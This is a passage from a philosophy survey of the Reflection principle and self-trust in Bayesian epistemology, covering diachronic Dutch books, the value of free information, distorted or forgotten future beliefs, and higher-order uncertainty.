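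Skyrms assumes that credences obey the laws of probability, which is awkward for the cases where strong self-trust is most appealing. Under that assumption, nobody may be unsure of the 87,653rd digit of pi, so strictly speaking his result doesn't cover someone who leaves a program running overnight to compute it. However, the step with the two tickets seems to require only that A will be worth 70 cents tomorrow if X costs 70 cents. For a single person, this means she has to know her own credences, whereas in a market anyone can look up the price of X.

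### Would she take the bets?

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, objects that someone who foresees the sure loss will refuse the bets that lead to it. The overcautious tenant can predict that if she accepts tonight's two bets, then on waking up at 0.7 she will sell back for 70 cents a ticket that cost her 90. She will lose 10 cents whatever happens if she accepts and nothing if she refuses, so she refuses. Maher sees no conflict between her refusal and her credences. Somebody who is 50% sure of rain may turn down an even bet on it if he will have to pay tax on his winnings and can't deduct his losses. The tenant can treat tomorrow's resale as a similar tax.

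The bookmaker might try to keep tomorrow's offer secret. If the agent thinks that offer unlikely enough, she will accept tonight's bets and may end up losing. Maher replies that it isn't irrational to run a risk for the sake of a likely gain. His neighbour could shoot him when he walks past, but he isn't irrational to go for a walk. A defender of the argument might instead claim that rational people never expect to make choices that they now consider mistaken. Maher answers that this claim just restates Reflection, which would make the argument circular.

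Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replies that Maher leaves out the bets a bookmaker can still offer after being refused. Skyrms is discussing people who plan to break the rule of conditionalisation, but his calculation also works for the tenant. Suppose she refuses to bet tonight, and the bookmaker comes back in the morning. If she has woken up at 0.7, she will sell him a new ticket on the dog for 70 cents. Tonight she thinks the ticket would be worth 90 cents in that case. Refusing therefore gives her a 50% chance of making what she now considers a 20-cent mistake, for an expected loss of 10 cents, the same as if she accepts.

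If the bookmaker also adds a tiny payment for each bet she accepts, she will prefer the sure loss, because it involves more bets. His offer to come back is also sincere. If he shares her opinions tonight and conditionalises on what he learns, he will think in the morning that the ticket is worth 90 cents and be glad to buy it for 70.

Skyrms's reply shows that foresight doesn't protect the tenant, but it also makes her opinion tonight harder to blame for the loss. She expects to lose money because she will sell too cheaply in the morning, and she can't prevent that now. If she lowered her conditional credence from 0.9 to 0.7, she would no longer expect to lose anything, but she would still sell the same ticket at the same price, and a dog would be no less likely. If she has good reason to think she is overcautious in the mornings, she seems right to keep the 0.9. Skyrms agrees with Maher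 that rationality does not require coherence whatever the consequences, and Briggs concludes that this Dutch book reveals self-doubt, not inconsistency.

Van Fraassen also gave an argument that didn't rely on bets. He compared a credence to a promise, and thought that people with integrity must stand behind the commitments they expect to make. If I said that I might not marry you even if I promised to, you would have reason to doubt my integrity. He thought the same of someone whose credence isn't 0.7 on the supposition that it will later be 0.7. Maher agrees that a credence is a kind of commitment, because it restricts the bets a person can accept at the time. But the tenant doesn't expect to break any commitment, since in the morning she will trade at the prices her credences then require. She is more like someone who says today that deciding to marry you would be foolish. She may be wrong,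 but she hasn't shown a lack of integrity.

### Betting on something one can influence

A reader of Demski's essay objected that the betting arguments all involve a bet on the agent's own future belief, which she may be able to influence. A ticket that pays the tenant $1 if her belief is 0.7 when she wakes up gives her a reason to make it 0.7. The reader argued that the proof has to rule out such influence without assuming the orderly relation between present and future beliefs that it is supposed to establish. The proof also has to assume that the agent can form beliefs about herself and can tell which later beliefs will count as hers.

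Once she has accepted the three bets, she can't avoid the loss by manipulating her future credence, because she loses 10 cents in every column of the table. In Demski's version, the payments on the note and the ticket cancel at any credence she chooses. Manipulation causes a difficulty earlier, when she sets her prices. If owning a ticket on her future credence changes what that credence is likely to be, her expected credence for tomorrow depends on which tickets she owns, so the bookmaker has no single figure to compare with her credence today.

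Demski replied that logical induction answers all of this. It specifies exactly how the later beliefs come about and allows the reasoner to have beliefs about itself, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner comes to trust its later beliefs. The reader responded that the argument then depends on logical induction, and the general idea that a rational agent can't be exploited is not enough. Demski conceded this, describing radical probabilism as a way of getting people interested in logical induction. The concession seems logically right to me, and it means the simple betting proofs must assume that the bets themselves do not affect what the agent will believe.

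### The value of free information

The last argument, which doesn't involve a bookmaker, rests on I. J. Good's 1967 proof that someone who will conditionalise never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a choice. Suppose the patient can take a treatment that always works but puts her in bed for two days, while the illness, if untreated, puts her in bed for ten. Without the test, treating all 1,000 patients would lead to 2,000 days in bed and treating none would lead to 1,000, so her best option is to go untreated, with an expected one day in bed. With the test, she can take the treatment only if the result is positive. The 270 patients with positive results then spend 540 days in bed, and the 10 whose illness the test misses spend another 100, so her expected time in bed falls to 0.64 days.

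The proof starts from the fact that, after either result, she can still choose whatever she would have chosen without the test. So her best choice after each result is at least as good, judged by her credences at that point, and is therefore at least as good on average over the results. She expects to gain unless one option would be best whatever the result. The proof depends on her judging each option after a positive result just as she now judges it on the supposition of a positive result, which conditionalising ensures.

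Skyrms later extended the theorem to learning without stated evidence. If the tenant satisfies strong self-trust, the credences she will have if she wakes up with a credence of 0.8 match her present credences on the supposition that she will wake up that way. The proof then still works with her future credence in place of the test result. If the value of her options depends on several claims, she needs the more demanding version, which covers all her credences together. Maher lists the other conditions: the learning must not use up anything she values or change her options, she must choose the option with the highest expected value at the time, and her decision to learn must not be evidence about things it doesn't cause.

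Without strong self-trust, free learning can look harmful. Maher describes a bet on a coin toss that wins $1 if you are right and loses $2 if you are wrong. The tenant would decline a bet tonight on the same terms about whether there is a dog upstairs, because her probability is 0.5 and she would expect to lose 50 cents. If she first listens for real barks, she will be 80% sure one way or the other and can expect to win 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $2, or 40 cents. If she will hear only the pipes, she will be just as eager to bet in the morning, but tonight she expects that bet to lose her 50 cents, so she would do better to decide before she goes to bed.

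Huttegger proved a converse for cases with finitely many possibilities. Someone who expects free learning never to make her choices worse, whatever decision she faces, must satisfy a condition of this kind. To see why, suppose that the tenant's credence in X tonight, on the supposition that she will wake up with credence y in X, is c rather than y. She is offered a ticket on X at a price between c and y, called off unless she wakes up with credence y. If c is higher, she would buy the ticket tonight but refuse it in the morning. If c is lower, she would refuse it tonight but buy it in the morning. Either way, she expects tonight that she will do worse by waiting until morning to decide.

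The argument supports the full equation only if "whatever decision she faces" includes decisions whose outcomes depend on her own future credences. The timid tenant, who learns the truth about the dog but moves only to 0.6 or 0.4, violates strong self-trust. Yet if her options depend only on whether there is a dog, she never expects to do worse by waiting, because her credence always moves in the right direction. She expects to do worse only if she is offered something like an 80-cent ticket on the dog that is called off unless she wakes up with credence 0.6. Tonight she is certain that this ticket would win if it weren't called off, but in the morning she would refuse it. Ordinary decisions about dogs and leases therefore support only something weaker than the equation.

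The argument also assumes that she regards what will happen overnight as learning. Maher suggests that this is the same as satisfying Reflection with regard to it. If you ask a man how a coin will land, knowing that he can control the toss and will tell you the truth, you expect to learn the answer. If you know instead that he has no idea but could talk you into anything, you expect to become just as certain without learning anything. On Maher's view, a rational person must satisfy the equation for every change of mind that she counts as learning, but she may expect other changes that she does not count as learning.

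## When future beliefs are expected to be distorted or forgotten

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen described an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you become certain that you will take it before tomorrow. Strong self-trust then requires you to be 99% sure now that you can fly, because you know you will be tomorrow. But the fact that you will take the drug is no evidence that you can fly. Van Fraassen quotes Christensen as saying that in some cases satisfying Reflection would be "downright stupid".

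In the same year, William Talbott published a case that doesn't involve a drug. You are eating spaghetti for dinner. By next year you will have forgotten this meal, though you will remember that you have spaghetti about one evening in ten. Your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.1, and strong self-trust requires you to have that credence now, while you are eating it. Your later self will know less than you do but, unlike the person on LSQ, will be reasoning perfectly well, because 0.1 is the right credence for somebody who remembers only the frequency.

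You can foresee becoming less confident even if you will lose no memories. Briggs retells Frank Arntzenius's story of a traveller whom monks escort to Shangri-la. They toss a fair coin to choose between the mountain road and the sea. If they go by sea, the monks will replace his memories of the trip with memories of mountains. They go through the mountains, so the monks leave his memory alone. But when he arrives, he can't tell his real memories from the ones the monks would have planted, and his credence that he came by the mountains drops from 1 to 1/2. He can foresee this drop while he is on the road, but he has no reason to doubt his route then, because he can see the mountains.

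These stories are far-fetched, but they raise a realistic problem. As Briggs points out, merely thinking that you might take LSQ is enough to violate strong self-trust.

### A tablet that might not agree with her

The tenant has credence 0.3 that her lease would allow a second dog. If she spends the evening studying the lease with a clear head, she thinks she has a 20% chance of finding good support for this and ending up at 0.9. Otherwise she will end up at 0.15. Her expected credence is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.3, and she would trust either result.

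But she has taken a tablet for her cold that makes one person in ten wake up 90% sure of whatever they were hoping for, regardless of what they read the night before. This side effect has nothing to do with the lease, so even if she gets it, a second dog is still only 30% likely to be allowed.

| What happens overnight | Probability | Credence tomorrow | Probability that this happens and the lease allows a second dog |
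|---|---|---|---|
| Clear head, finds support | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| Clear head, finds none | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.108 |
| Side effect | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.030 |

She has a 0.28 chance of waking up with credence 0.9 that the lease allows a second dog, and a 0.192 chance that she wakes up with that credence and the lease does allow one. Her current credence, conditional on waking up at 0.9, is therefore 0.192 divided by 0.28, or about 0.69. Her expected credence for tomorrow is 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.15 = 0.36, which differs from her current credence, so the martingale property fails too.

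A 10% risk matters this much because she would rarely reach a credence of 0.9 without the tablet. If she does wake up that confident, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the tablet is responsible. But she can trust a credence of 0.15, because the tablet can't have caused it.

### Van Fraassen's defence

Van Fraassen defended Reflection against such cases in 1995 by asking whether the person will still be in charge of her opinions. If she will be, he thinks her integrity commits her to changing her mind only in ways she now endorses. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes philosophical materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. The scientist shouldn't predict his conversion to materialism as he might predict that his hair will turn grey. He should say that, since he has been warned, he will take care to change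 his mind only for good reasons. Similarly, people who forecast rain from the pain in their chilblains start to wait for more pain before predicting rain if the chilblains get worse.

The tenant might be able to do the same. If she remembers the tablet in the morning and can still reason about it, she can lower her credence to 0.69 when she feels 90% confident. Her credence tomorrow will then be either 0.69 or 0.15. Its expected value is again 0.3, so strong self-trust holds.

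But the tablet may prevent her from making this correction. Van Fraassen answers that she then won't have a real opinion. Reflection doesn't apply to a time when she will be dead or in a coma, and he adds cases in which someone talks in her sleep or repeats what a torturer dictates. He admits that no clear line separates these cases from fear, tiredness, or a diner who feels sure he can drive home after two bottles of wine and a brandy. Richard Jeffrey had proposed restricting the principle to changes of mind that the person herself considers reasonable. Van Fraassen hoped to avoid revising the principle by not counting the worst cases as changes of mind.

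The arithmetic partly supports him. If a credence produced by the tablet isn't an opinion, only the first row of the table counts as a case in which she has a credence of 0.9, and 0.162 divided by 0.18 is 0.9. But if her friend tells her only that she will wake up feeling 90% sure, her credence now should still be 0.69. It is also hard to believe that the diner has no opinion about his driving, since he is about to act on it.

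Van Fraassen discusses Talbott's case with croissants in place of spaghetti. He suggests that a year later, a sensible person would have a view about how often he used to eat croissants but none about a particular morning, and that such a completely vague opinion can't conflict with his present certainty. This seems too strict about what the person may believe next year. A known frequency of one in ten is a better basis for a credence than people usually have, and if somebody offered him a bet on that morning, he would know which odds to accept. Van Fraassen also asks why anyone would bother to form a later opinion that he now regards as irrelevant to the truth. He would form it because by then he will have no better evidence.

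### Correcting for the distortion

Briggs accepts the counterexamples and restricts the principle to exclude them. Her Qualified Reflection requires the tenant to satisfy the equation only if she is certain that she will conditionalise and that anything she becomes certain of will be true. The proof for the patient with the test result relied on the same two assumptions. LSQ violates the first assumption if it makes people overreact to their evidence. It violates the second if it plants false evidence, such as the memory of a voice from the clouds announcing that they can fly. Talbott's diner and the traveller to Shangri-la both violate the first, because their later credences will no longer be based on everything they know now.

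Taken alone, Qualified Reflection would be of little practical use, since it doesn't apply to anybody who has the slightest doubt about her future reasoning. Briggs therefore gives a second principle, Distorted Reflection, for people who have such doubts:

P_n(X given P_m(X) = y) = y − D_y

Here D_y is the amount by which the tenant expects y to exceed the credence that her evidence will support. To calculate it, she lists the pieces of evidence she might have when she ends up at y. Let each W combine one of these with the claim that she ends up at y. Then

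D_y = the sum over all W of [y − P_n(X given W)] × P_n(W), divided by P_n(P_m(X) = y).

Suppose the tablet can affect what the tenant concludes from the lease but not what she finds in it. She might wake up at 0.9 after finding support, which has a probability of 0.2 whether or not the side effect occurs. Her evidence then supports 0.9, so the excess is zero. Or she might wake up at 0.9 after finding no support, which can happen only through the side effect and has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Her evidence then supports 0.15, so the excess is 0.75. D_y is therefore 0.75 × 0.08 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.21, and 0.9 − 0.21 gives 0.69 again.

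With LSQ, if no evidence you might get could support a credence of 0.99 that you can fly, the correction cancels the whole effect of the prediction, so your credence stays the same. Other cases need only a small correction. Maher imagines a magician called Persi. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin has landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If you suppose that he will convince you it landed heads, you should be 95% sure of heads. That is 90% for the chance that he knows, plus half of the remaining 10% for the chance that he guesses correctly, which makes the correction from certainty 0.05.

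The correction can also be zero for somebody who expects to reason badly. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a "Rational Joe" who sometimes misjudges the weight of his evidence, but is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it. His expected errors cancel out, so he satisfies the equation. Briggs regards this as a lucky coincidence that arises because Joe doesn't know which way he will go wrong.

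Distorted Reflection holds for everyone whose credences obey the laws of probability, so it isn't a new rule about how far to trust oneself. If one multiplies out the sum, D_y equals y minus the conditional credence on the left-hand side, so the equation just sets that credence equal to itself. Briggs compares her formula to Bayes's theorem, which also follows from the laws of probability and is useful because it breaks a difficult calculation into easier ones. The formula helps the tenant get to 0.69, but she has to supply her own estimate of the tablet's effect.

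### Incoherence and self-doubt

If the tenant is right to have a credence of 0.69, she violates strong self-trust, and van Fraassen's bookmaker can sell her a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Briggs replies that Dutch books don't all expose the same fault. Someone who believes both that her lease allows dogs and that it doesn't is incoherent, since her beliefs can't both be true. But someone who believes that she holds these two beliefs may well be right, and may even have good evidence for it. Briggs calls this second case self-doubt.

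To test whether bets reveal incoherence, Briggs holds fixed the bets that a person's actual credences lead her to accept and asks how they would turn out in other possible situations, including ones in which she had different beliefs. The bets reveal incoherence if they lose in every situation.

The overcautious tenant's three bets cost her 10 cents whatever happened. If she wakes up with a credence other than 0.7, she has made the first two bets but not the third, which was to sell her ticket back. If she had woken up at 0.7 and there had been a dog, the first two would have won her 20 cents. She would have lost money in that situation only because her different opinion would have led her to sell the ticket too cheaply. By Briggs's test, the bets therefore reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence. The corresponding bets against someone who breaks the rule of conditionalisation do reveal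 incoherence, according to Briggs, because they lose in every situation the test allows.

That contrast depends on which situations the test allows. Briggs assumes that people can't be mistaken about their evidence, and so leaves out situations where their evidence differs from what they learned. A defender of van Fraassen could ask for the same treatment of someone who can't be mistaken about her own credences. The situation in which the tenant wakes up with a credence of 0.7 would then be left out too, and her loss would be certain again. But Briggs's verdict on the tenant doesn't depend on the test, because the tenant has good evidence about the tablet.

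Michael Rescorla denies that there has to be a loss. He argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) that van Fraassen's argument works only if the bookmaker has infallible access to the agent's credences, and that nothing justifies considering only such bookmakers. A bookmaker who wrongly thinks the tenant has woken up with a credence of 0.7, or fails to notice that she has, can't be sure of offering the third bet at the right time.

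### A future self as an adviser

Forgetting calls for a different repair than a drug does, because a person who forgets may still reason well. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, compares your future self to an outside adviser, such as a weather forecaster. If you defer completely to a forecaster, you trust both her information and her judgment. But suppose you have been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, says the chance of rain is 5%. You should believe what she would believe if you told her about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her.

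Elga applies this to the future self. If Q is the complete set of credences that the tenant will have later, and E is what she knows now but will have forgotten by then, his rule is

P_n(X given P_m = Q) = Q(X given E).

Talbott's diner can then stay certain that he ate the spaghetti. Next year his credence that he ate it will be 0.1, but his credence that he ate it given that he had vivid memories that evening of eating it will be close to 1.

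Some philosophers had proposed that Reflection not apply when people expect to forget something. Elga objects that this throws away good advice. The tenant knows today that the dog upstairs weighs 30 kilos. By next month she will have forgotten this, but she will have asked the landlord about the building's weight limit. Suppose she learns now that next month her credence that the dog breaks the rules will be 0.2, but her credence conditional on its weighing 30 kilos will be 0.9. Her credence today should then be 0.9. The rule lets her combine the dog's weight, which she will forget, with what she will learn about the limit.

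Elga needs a further amendment for people who lose track of time. You are waiting for a train that has a 50% chance of coming, and if it comes, it will come in exactly an hour. You have no watch, so after 55 minutes you will think the hour may already be over, and your credence that the train will come will have dropped to, say, 0.4. You know this at the start, but it gives you no reason to lower your credence to 0.4 now. Your present credence should match the credence you will have after 55 minutes on the supposition that exactly 55 minutes have passed.

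Bad judgment is harder to correct for than forgetting. If Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and sure that he drives perfectly, supplying a forgotten fact won't correct his later opinion. Elga says he has no general answer to how far one should trust an adviser's judgment, since that depends on the adviser and the subject, but he thinks complete trust is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster were confident of snow, he would believe her, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. He would treat his own future opinion the same way. Strong self-trust, however, applies to every value of y and every claim, including the claim that it will rain eggplants.

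Another repair concerns how well people know their own minds. The informal argument for Reflection is that someone who expects to reason well and gain information should defer to her later self. The formal proofs add the assumption that she knows exactly what her credences are. Aaron Bronfman replaces this assumption of perfect access with self-trust, which is formally weaker and which he thinks also improves the informal argument. A proof from self-trust may bring the formal argument closer to people's reasons for relying on themselves, but it can hardly persuade someone who doesn't trust herself to begin with.

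### Trusting a way of thinking

Demski answers these cases by saying that a rational agent trusts the next result of a sound way of thinking, rather than whatever she will come to believe. The tenant's successive states of belief form a series, P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on. If she keeps thinking about the lease, the series continues with P_4. If she takes a psychedelic pill instead, the next state is some unrelated Q, and her later beliefs develop from Q. She can satisfy strong self-trust with respect to P_4 and give no weight to Q.

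The second series may be rational in itself. Q could be the present opinion of a careful stranger who has always reasoned well by her own standards. But the tenant has no particular reason to trust this stranger, and she wouldn't endorse a series that starts with her own beliefs and then continues with the stranger's.

In the tablet example, the way of thinking is to spend an evening reading the lease with a clear head. This leads to a credence of 0.9 or 0.15, and the equation holds for both. The equation fails only if P_m stands for the credence she will actually have in the morning, including any change caused by the tablet's side effect. This is close to Huttegger's distinction between planned and actual credences.

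A reader asked Demski how this followed from the axioms of radical probabilism, and whether someone could define sound thinking so loosely that she trusted whatever she believed next. Demski admitted that it didn't follow and called it a sensible interpretation of the axioms. The axioms describe a series of credences without identifying which came from thought and which from a pill. Demski also grants that people have no exact description of their own thinking, so they can't always tell whether an influence continues or disrupts it. A logical inductor at least has a mathematical definition.

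### Whether the restriction makes the condition trivial

All these restrictions could be accused of making the principle trivial. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to be about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. He also discusses Haim Gaifman's definition of an expert as anyone for whose credences the equation holds. Spohn observes that this definition makes the advice to trust experts a tautology. The advice to trust sound ways of thinking would also be a tautology if the only test of soundness were that one satisfies the equation with respect to them.

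Briggs's version avoids this because it describes the favourable changes without mentioning trust. It can also require an unwelcome drop in confidence. Luc Bovens imagines a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. If she expects to get true evidence and respond to it properly, Briggs says, she must satisfy the equation. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that her credence will end up at 0.01, and that otherwise it will be 0.95. Then her credence today should be about 0.2, however exciting the results look.

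But Briggs's test is less helpful when the standards of good reasoning are in question. In one of her examples, an agnostic considers a doctoral programme whose professors all think that people may choose what to believe. He expects that studying there would make him 90% sure that God exists. He needn't satisfy the equation if he thinks the programme would ruin his judgment, but he must if he thinks it would make him sensitive to evidence he now misses. If he thinks it would do some of each, he should move part of the way towards 90%. He can't use the formal conditions to determine which description is correct.

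They also leave out the tenant at her desk with the lease, who has no list of possible evidence to conditionalise on. In *Superconditioning* (2024), Huttegger tries to say when a change of mind like hers is a response to evidence, even if she can't name what she has learned. He represents the change as conditionalisation in a more detailed probability model than her own. Adding detail won't exclude every bad change of mind. The tenant who mistakes the heating pipes for a dog is equally likely to wake up with a credence of 0.8 or 0.2, just as if she had heard an informative bark, so one could add an imaginary bark to the model and represent her as learning from it. To rule this out, one has to know that the noise comes from the pipes.

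So for changes of mind that involve no stated evidence, nobody has found a formal test of soundness that could replace the agent's own judgment. The restricted condition still constrains her, because that judgment commits her in advance. If the tenant considers a clear-headed evening with the lease a sound way to settle the matter, she has to accept whatever she will conclude, including the 0.15 she hopes to avoid. She can't call the evening sound supposing it will favour a second dog and unsound supposing it won't, unless she can point to something like the tablet that would explain the difference.

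## When one is unsure what one's own evidence supports

Strong self-trust can fail even when nobody takes a tablet, forgets anything or reasons badly. Suppose the tenant knows that the dog upstairs is either a beagle or a basset, and thinks the two equally likely. Tomorrow she will hear it bark once. The breeds sound so alike to her that she won't be certain which one she has heard, but she will be 90% sure of the correct breed, whichever it is.

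Tonight she supposes that tomorrow she will be 90% sure the dog is a beagle. That will happen only if it is a beagle, so on this supposition her credence that it is one should now be 1, but strong self-trust requires 0.9. The martingale property still holds, because her expected credence for tomorrow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals her credence tonight.

The timid tenant, who learned the truth about the dog but only moved her credence to 0.6 or 0.4, violated the equation in the same way. But she was making a mistake, whereas here 0.9 may be the right credence. After the bark, the tenant could work out the breed if she could tell that her evidence supported a credence of 0.9 in a beagle. She can't tell, because for all she knows she has heard a basset, in which case her evidence supports only 0.1. The value of her credence is therefore evidence about the dog that she hasn't used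 in forming that credence.

### Doubting one's own response to the evidence

The tenant has higher-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one's own credences are or which credences one's evidence supports. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, gives the example of a pilot. Ground control warns him that his air will very probably run low on oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. In fact the air stays normal and he keeps reasoning perfectly, but until someone tells him so, he would be overconfident to be certain of it.

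Dorst argues in *Evidence* that disagreement gives another reason to allow such doubts. Suppose the tenant's sister has read the same lease and is less confident that it allows dogs. If the tenant were certain which credence the lease supports, she would conclude that her sister had misjudged it and ignore her opinion. Her sister's opinion can change her mind only if she admits that she may have misjudged the lease herself. She could admit this while knowing exactly what her own credence is, because her doubt is about whether that credence is right.

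Elga shows that such doubts are incompatible with a close relative of strong self-trust, which he calls Rational Reflection. It requires her to have the credences in Q on the supposition that Q is the set of credences her evidence supports. This applies to the claim "Q is the set of credences my evidence supports" itself. Her credence in that claim is 1 on the supposition that it is true, so Q must also give it a credence of 1. The same goes for every other set she thinks her evidence might support, so she must be certain that she ought to have no doubts of the pilot's kind.

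### One glance at an unmarked clock

The best-known example of higher-order uncertainty is a clock without numerals, which Elga credits to Timothy Williamson, as adapted by David Christensen. Elga's clock has a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next, but this version has only 12 positions, to simplify the arithmetic. Before her single glance at the clock, the tenant considers all 12 equally likely. Wherever the hand is, the glance will leave her with equal credence in its true position and the two next to it, and none in the rest.

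Let X be the claim that the hand is on 2 or 4. If the hand is on 3, she will think it equally likely to be on 2, 3 or 4, so her credence in X will be 2/3, although X is false. If the hand is on 4, she will think it equally likely to be on 3, 4 or 5, so her credence in X will be 1/3, although X is true.

| The hand is on | Number of positions | X | Her credence in X after the glance |
|---|---|---|---|
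| 3 | 1 | false | 2/3 |
| 2 or 4 | 2 | true | 1/3 |
| 1 or 5 | 2 | false | 1/3 |
| any other position | 7 | false | 0 |

Her credence in X will be 2/3 only if the hand is on 3. So if she supposes before looking that her credence in X will be 2/3, she should be certain that X is false. Under strong self-trust, she should instead be 2/3 sure that it is true. Once again, comparing averages does not reveal the conflict, because her expected credence is (2/3 + 4 × 1/3) / 12, or 1/6, which is also her credence before she looks.

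Elga's own puzzle is about the claim that the hand is on 3 or next to it. If the hand is on 3, the glance will make her certain of the claim (99% sure, in Elga's version). But she will also think the hand is probably on 2 or 4, in which case her evidence supports a credence of only 2/3 in the claim. She will therefore think her confidence is probably too high and definitely not too low. This makes her sound like Elga's Pangloss, who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed while knowing that he is often too confident of good outcomes and never too doubtful of them.

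Pangloss should become less confident, but Elga thinks the tenant need not. If the right credence for her is 2/3, then the hand is on 2 or 4, so it is on 3 or next to it, as she believed. Learning that she was too confident would therefore show her that her belief was true. Learning that he was too confident about the talks would give Pangloss no such reason to think they will succeed.

### New Reflection

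Elga's solution is to let the person one defers to use the same supposition. Think of the sets of credences that might be right as a panel of purported experts, one of them called Sherlock. If you suppose that Sherlock is the true expert, you shouldn't copy his present opinions, because he may not know that he is the expert. You should adopt the opinions he would have if he knew. Elga's New Rational Reflection, or New Reflection for short, is

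P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal),

where P is a rational person's credences, H is any claim, the upright bar means "given", and "ideal" means perfectly rational for her in her situation. For tomorrow's credences this becomes

P_n(X given P_m = Q) = Q(X given P_m = Q).

It has the same form as his earlier rule for people who expect to forget something, but here the later self lacks a fact about her own credences.

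New Reflection permits the credences in both the bark example and the clock example. If the tenant supposes tonight that tomorrow's credences will be the ones that favour a beagle, she is certain of a beagle. Her later self would also be certain of it on the same supposition, so both sides of the equation are 1. If the clock viewer supposes that she will have the credences that go with a hand on 3, both sides are 0 for the claim that the hand is on 2 or 4. Elga concludes that nothing is wrong with the clock viewer's state of mind.

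New Reflection also permits evidence that is always misleading. In an example of Dorst's, Sybil and Phan know that one of them has the credences their shared evidence supports. Sybil is 90% sure that it is Phan, and Phan is 90% sure that it is Sybil. Whichever of them it is, the evidence favours the other. New Reflection allows this because anyone who knew which credences the evidence supported would know who had them. Yet Sybil and Phan can both be certain that anyone who bets according to the evidence will lose, and that a credence of 1/2 would be closer to the truth.

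Dorst points out that natural versions of the clock share this fault, and the 12-position version does. Suppose the hand is on 3 and the tenant has narrowed it down to 2, 3 or 4. If it is on 3, her evidence supports a credence of 2/3 in X, but X is false. If it is on 2 or 4, her evidence supports a credence of 1/3, but X is true. So she can be certain that her evidence favours the wrong answer about X, though she can't tell which answer that is.

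### Trust

Dorst's alternative replaces exact values with thresholds. His principle, Trust, is

P_q(p | P_q(p) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Here P stands for the credences your evidence supports, whatever they are, and P_q for the credences it supports on the supposition that q is true. If you learn that your evidence supports a credence of at least t in p given q, then your own credence in p given q should be at least t. Dorst extends the principle to later evidence, provided that it includes everything you know now. Without the extra supposition q, the version for a future self is threshold trust:

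P_n(X given P_m(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Thresholds are useful here because an exact value rules out higher credences as well as lower ones. Learning that your evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.5 in a claim may count against the claim if you thought your evidence might support a credence of 1. Learning that it supports at least 0.5 rules out only lower values, so it can't count against the claim if the credences your evidence supports tend to be higher for true claims than for false ones.

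Trust also implies that if you learn that the supported credence is at most t, yours should be at most t, because a high credence in a claim is a low credence in its denial. Together, the two inequalities still don't entail the equation, as the example of the barks shows. If the tenant supposes that tomorrow's credence in a beagle will be at least 0.9, her credence is 1, which is at least 0.9. Supposing that it will be at most 0.9 gives her no new information, so her credence stays at 0.5, which is at most 0.9. Both inequalities hold, but if she supposes that it will be exactly 0.9, her credence is 1 rather than the 0.9 that the equation requires.

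The barks example also passes the test at every other threshold. If t is 0.1 or less, her later credence is sure to reach it, and her present credence of 0.5 is high enough. If t is between 0.1 and 0.9, her later credence will reach it only if the dog is a beagle. The clock example fails because her credence in X will reach 2/3 only if the hand is on 3, and on that supposition her present credence in X is 0.

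Dorst proves that Trust is equivalent to two conditions together. One is that you react to news as you know an expert would. The other is that learning that your evidence strongly supports a claim never makes you less confident of it. The clock case violates the second condition, because learning that the evidence strongly supports X would lower the tenant's credence in X from 1/6 to 0.

Threshold trust still limits how far her confidence can fall below the confidence she expects to have. If she is 90% sure that tomorrow she will be at least 90% sure of a claim, she must already be at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, sure of it. Dorst shows that no higher minimum holds in general.

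Trust also implies that if you should be certain of something, you should be certain that you should be. Many philosophers reject this implication, and the tenant's case conflicts with it. When the hand is on 3, she should be certain that it is on 2, 3 or 4. But for all she knows it is on 4, and then she shouldn't be certain of this, because she couldn't rule out 5. Dorst accepts the implication, but someone who thinks the tenant is reasonable will see it as a reason to reject Trust.

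### When a glance does harm

Dorst's main argument for Trust builds on Good's theorem about free information. Suppose the tenant can bet one dollar at even odds on whether the hand is on 2 or 4, taking whichever side she likes. If she doesn't look, she will bet against it, since her credence is only 1/6. She will win at ten positions and lose at two, for an average gain of 8/12 of a dollar, or about 67 cents.

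If she looks first, she will make the same bet at every position except 3. If the hand is on 3, her credence will be 2/3 and she will switch sides, which turns a win into a loss. Her average gain falls to 6/12 of a dollar, or 50 cents. She would do better not to look, even though the glance costs nothing and never leads her to rule out the hand's true position. In the case of the barks, by contrast, an even bet on the breed is worth nothing to her tonight but is certain to win tomorrow.

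Dorst proves that anyone who expects free evidence to be worth using in every decision must satisfy Trust. He conjectured that the converse holds in general, and he proves it for people like the clock viewer, who know how to weigh any given body of evidence and are unsure only which body they have. Dorst later discovered that the economist John Geanakoplos had found in 1989 that free evidence is always worth using in exactly the same class of cases, and takes the coincidence as a sign that Trust is the right principle.

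### From claims to quantities

The conjecture turned out to be false. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, found a counterexample with three possibilities, which could be three breeds. A bet wins $29 if the dog is a beagle, loses $3 if it is a basset and loses $13 if it is a collie. The tenant's credences tonight, and those she will have tomorrow in each case, are as follows:

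| | Beagle | Basset | Collie | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −$0.26 |
| Tomorrow, if it is a beagle | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | $6.90 |
| Tomorrow, if it is a basset | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | $0.30 |
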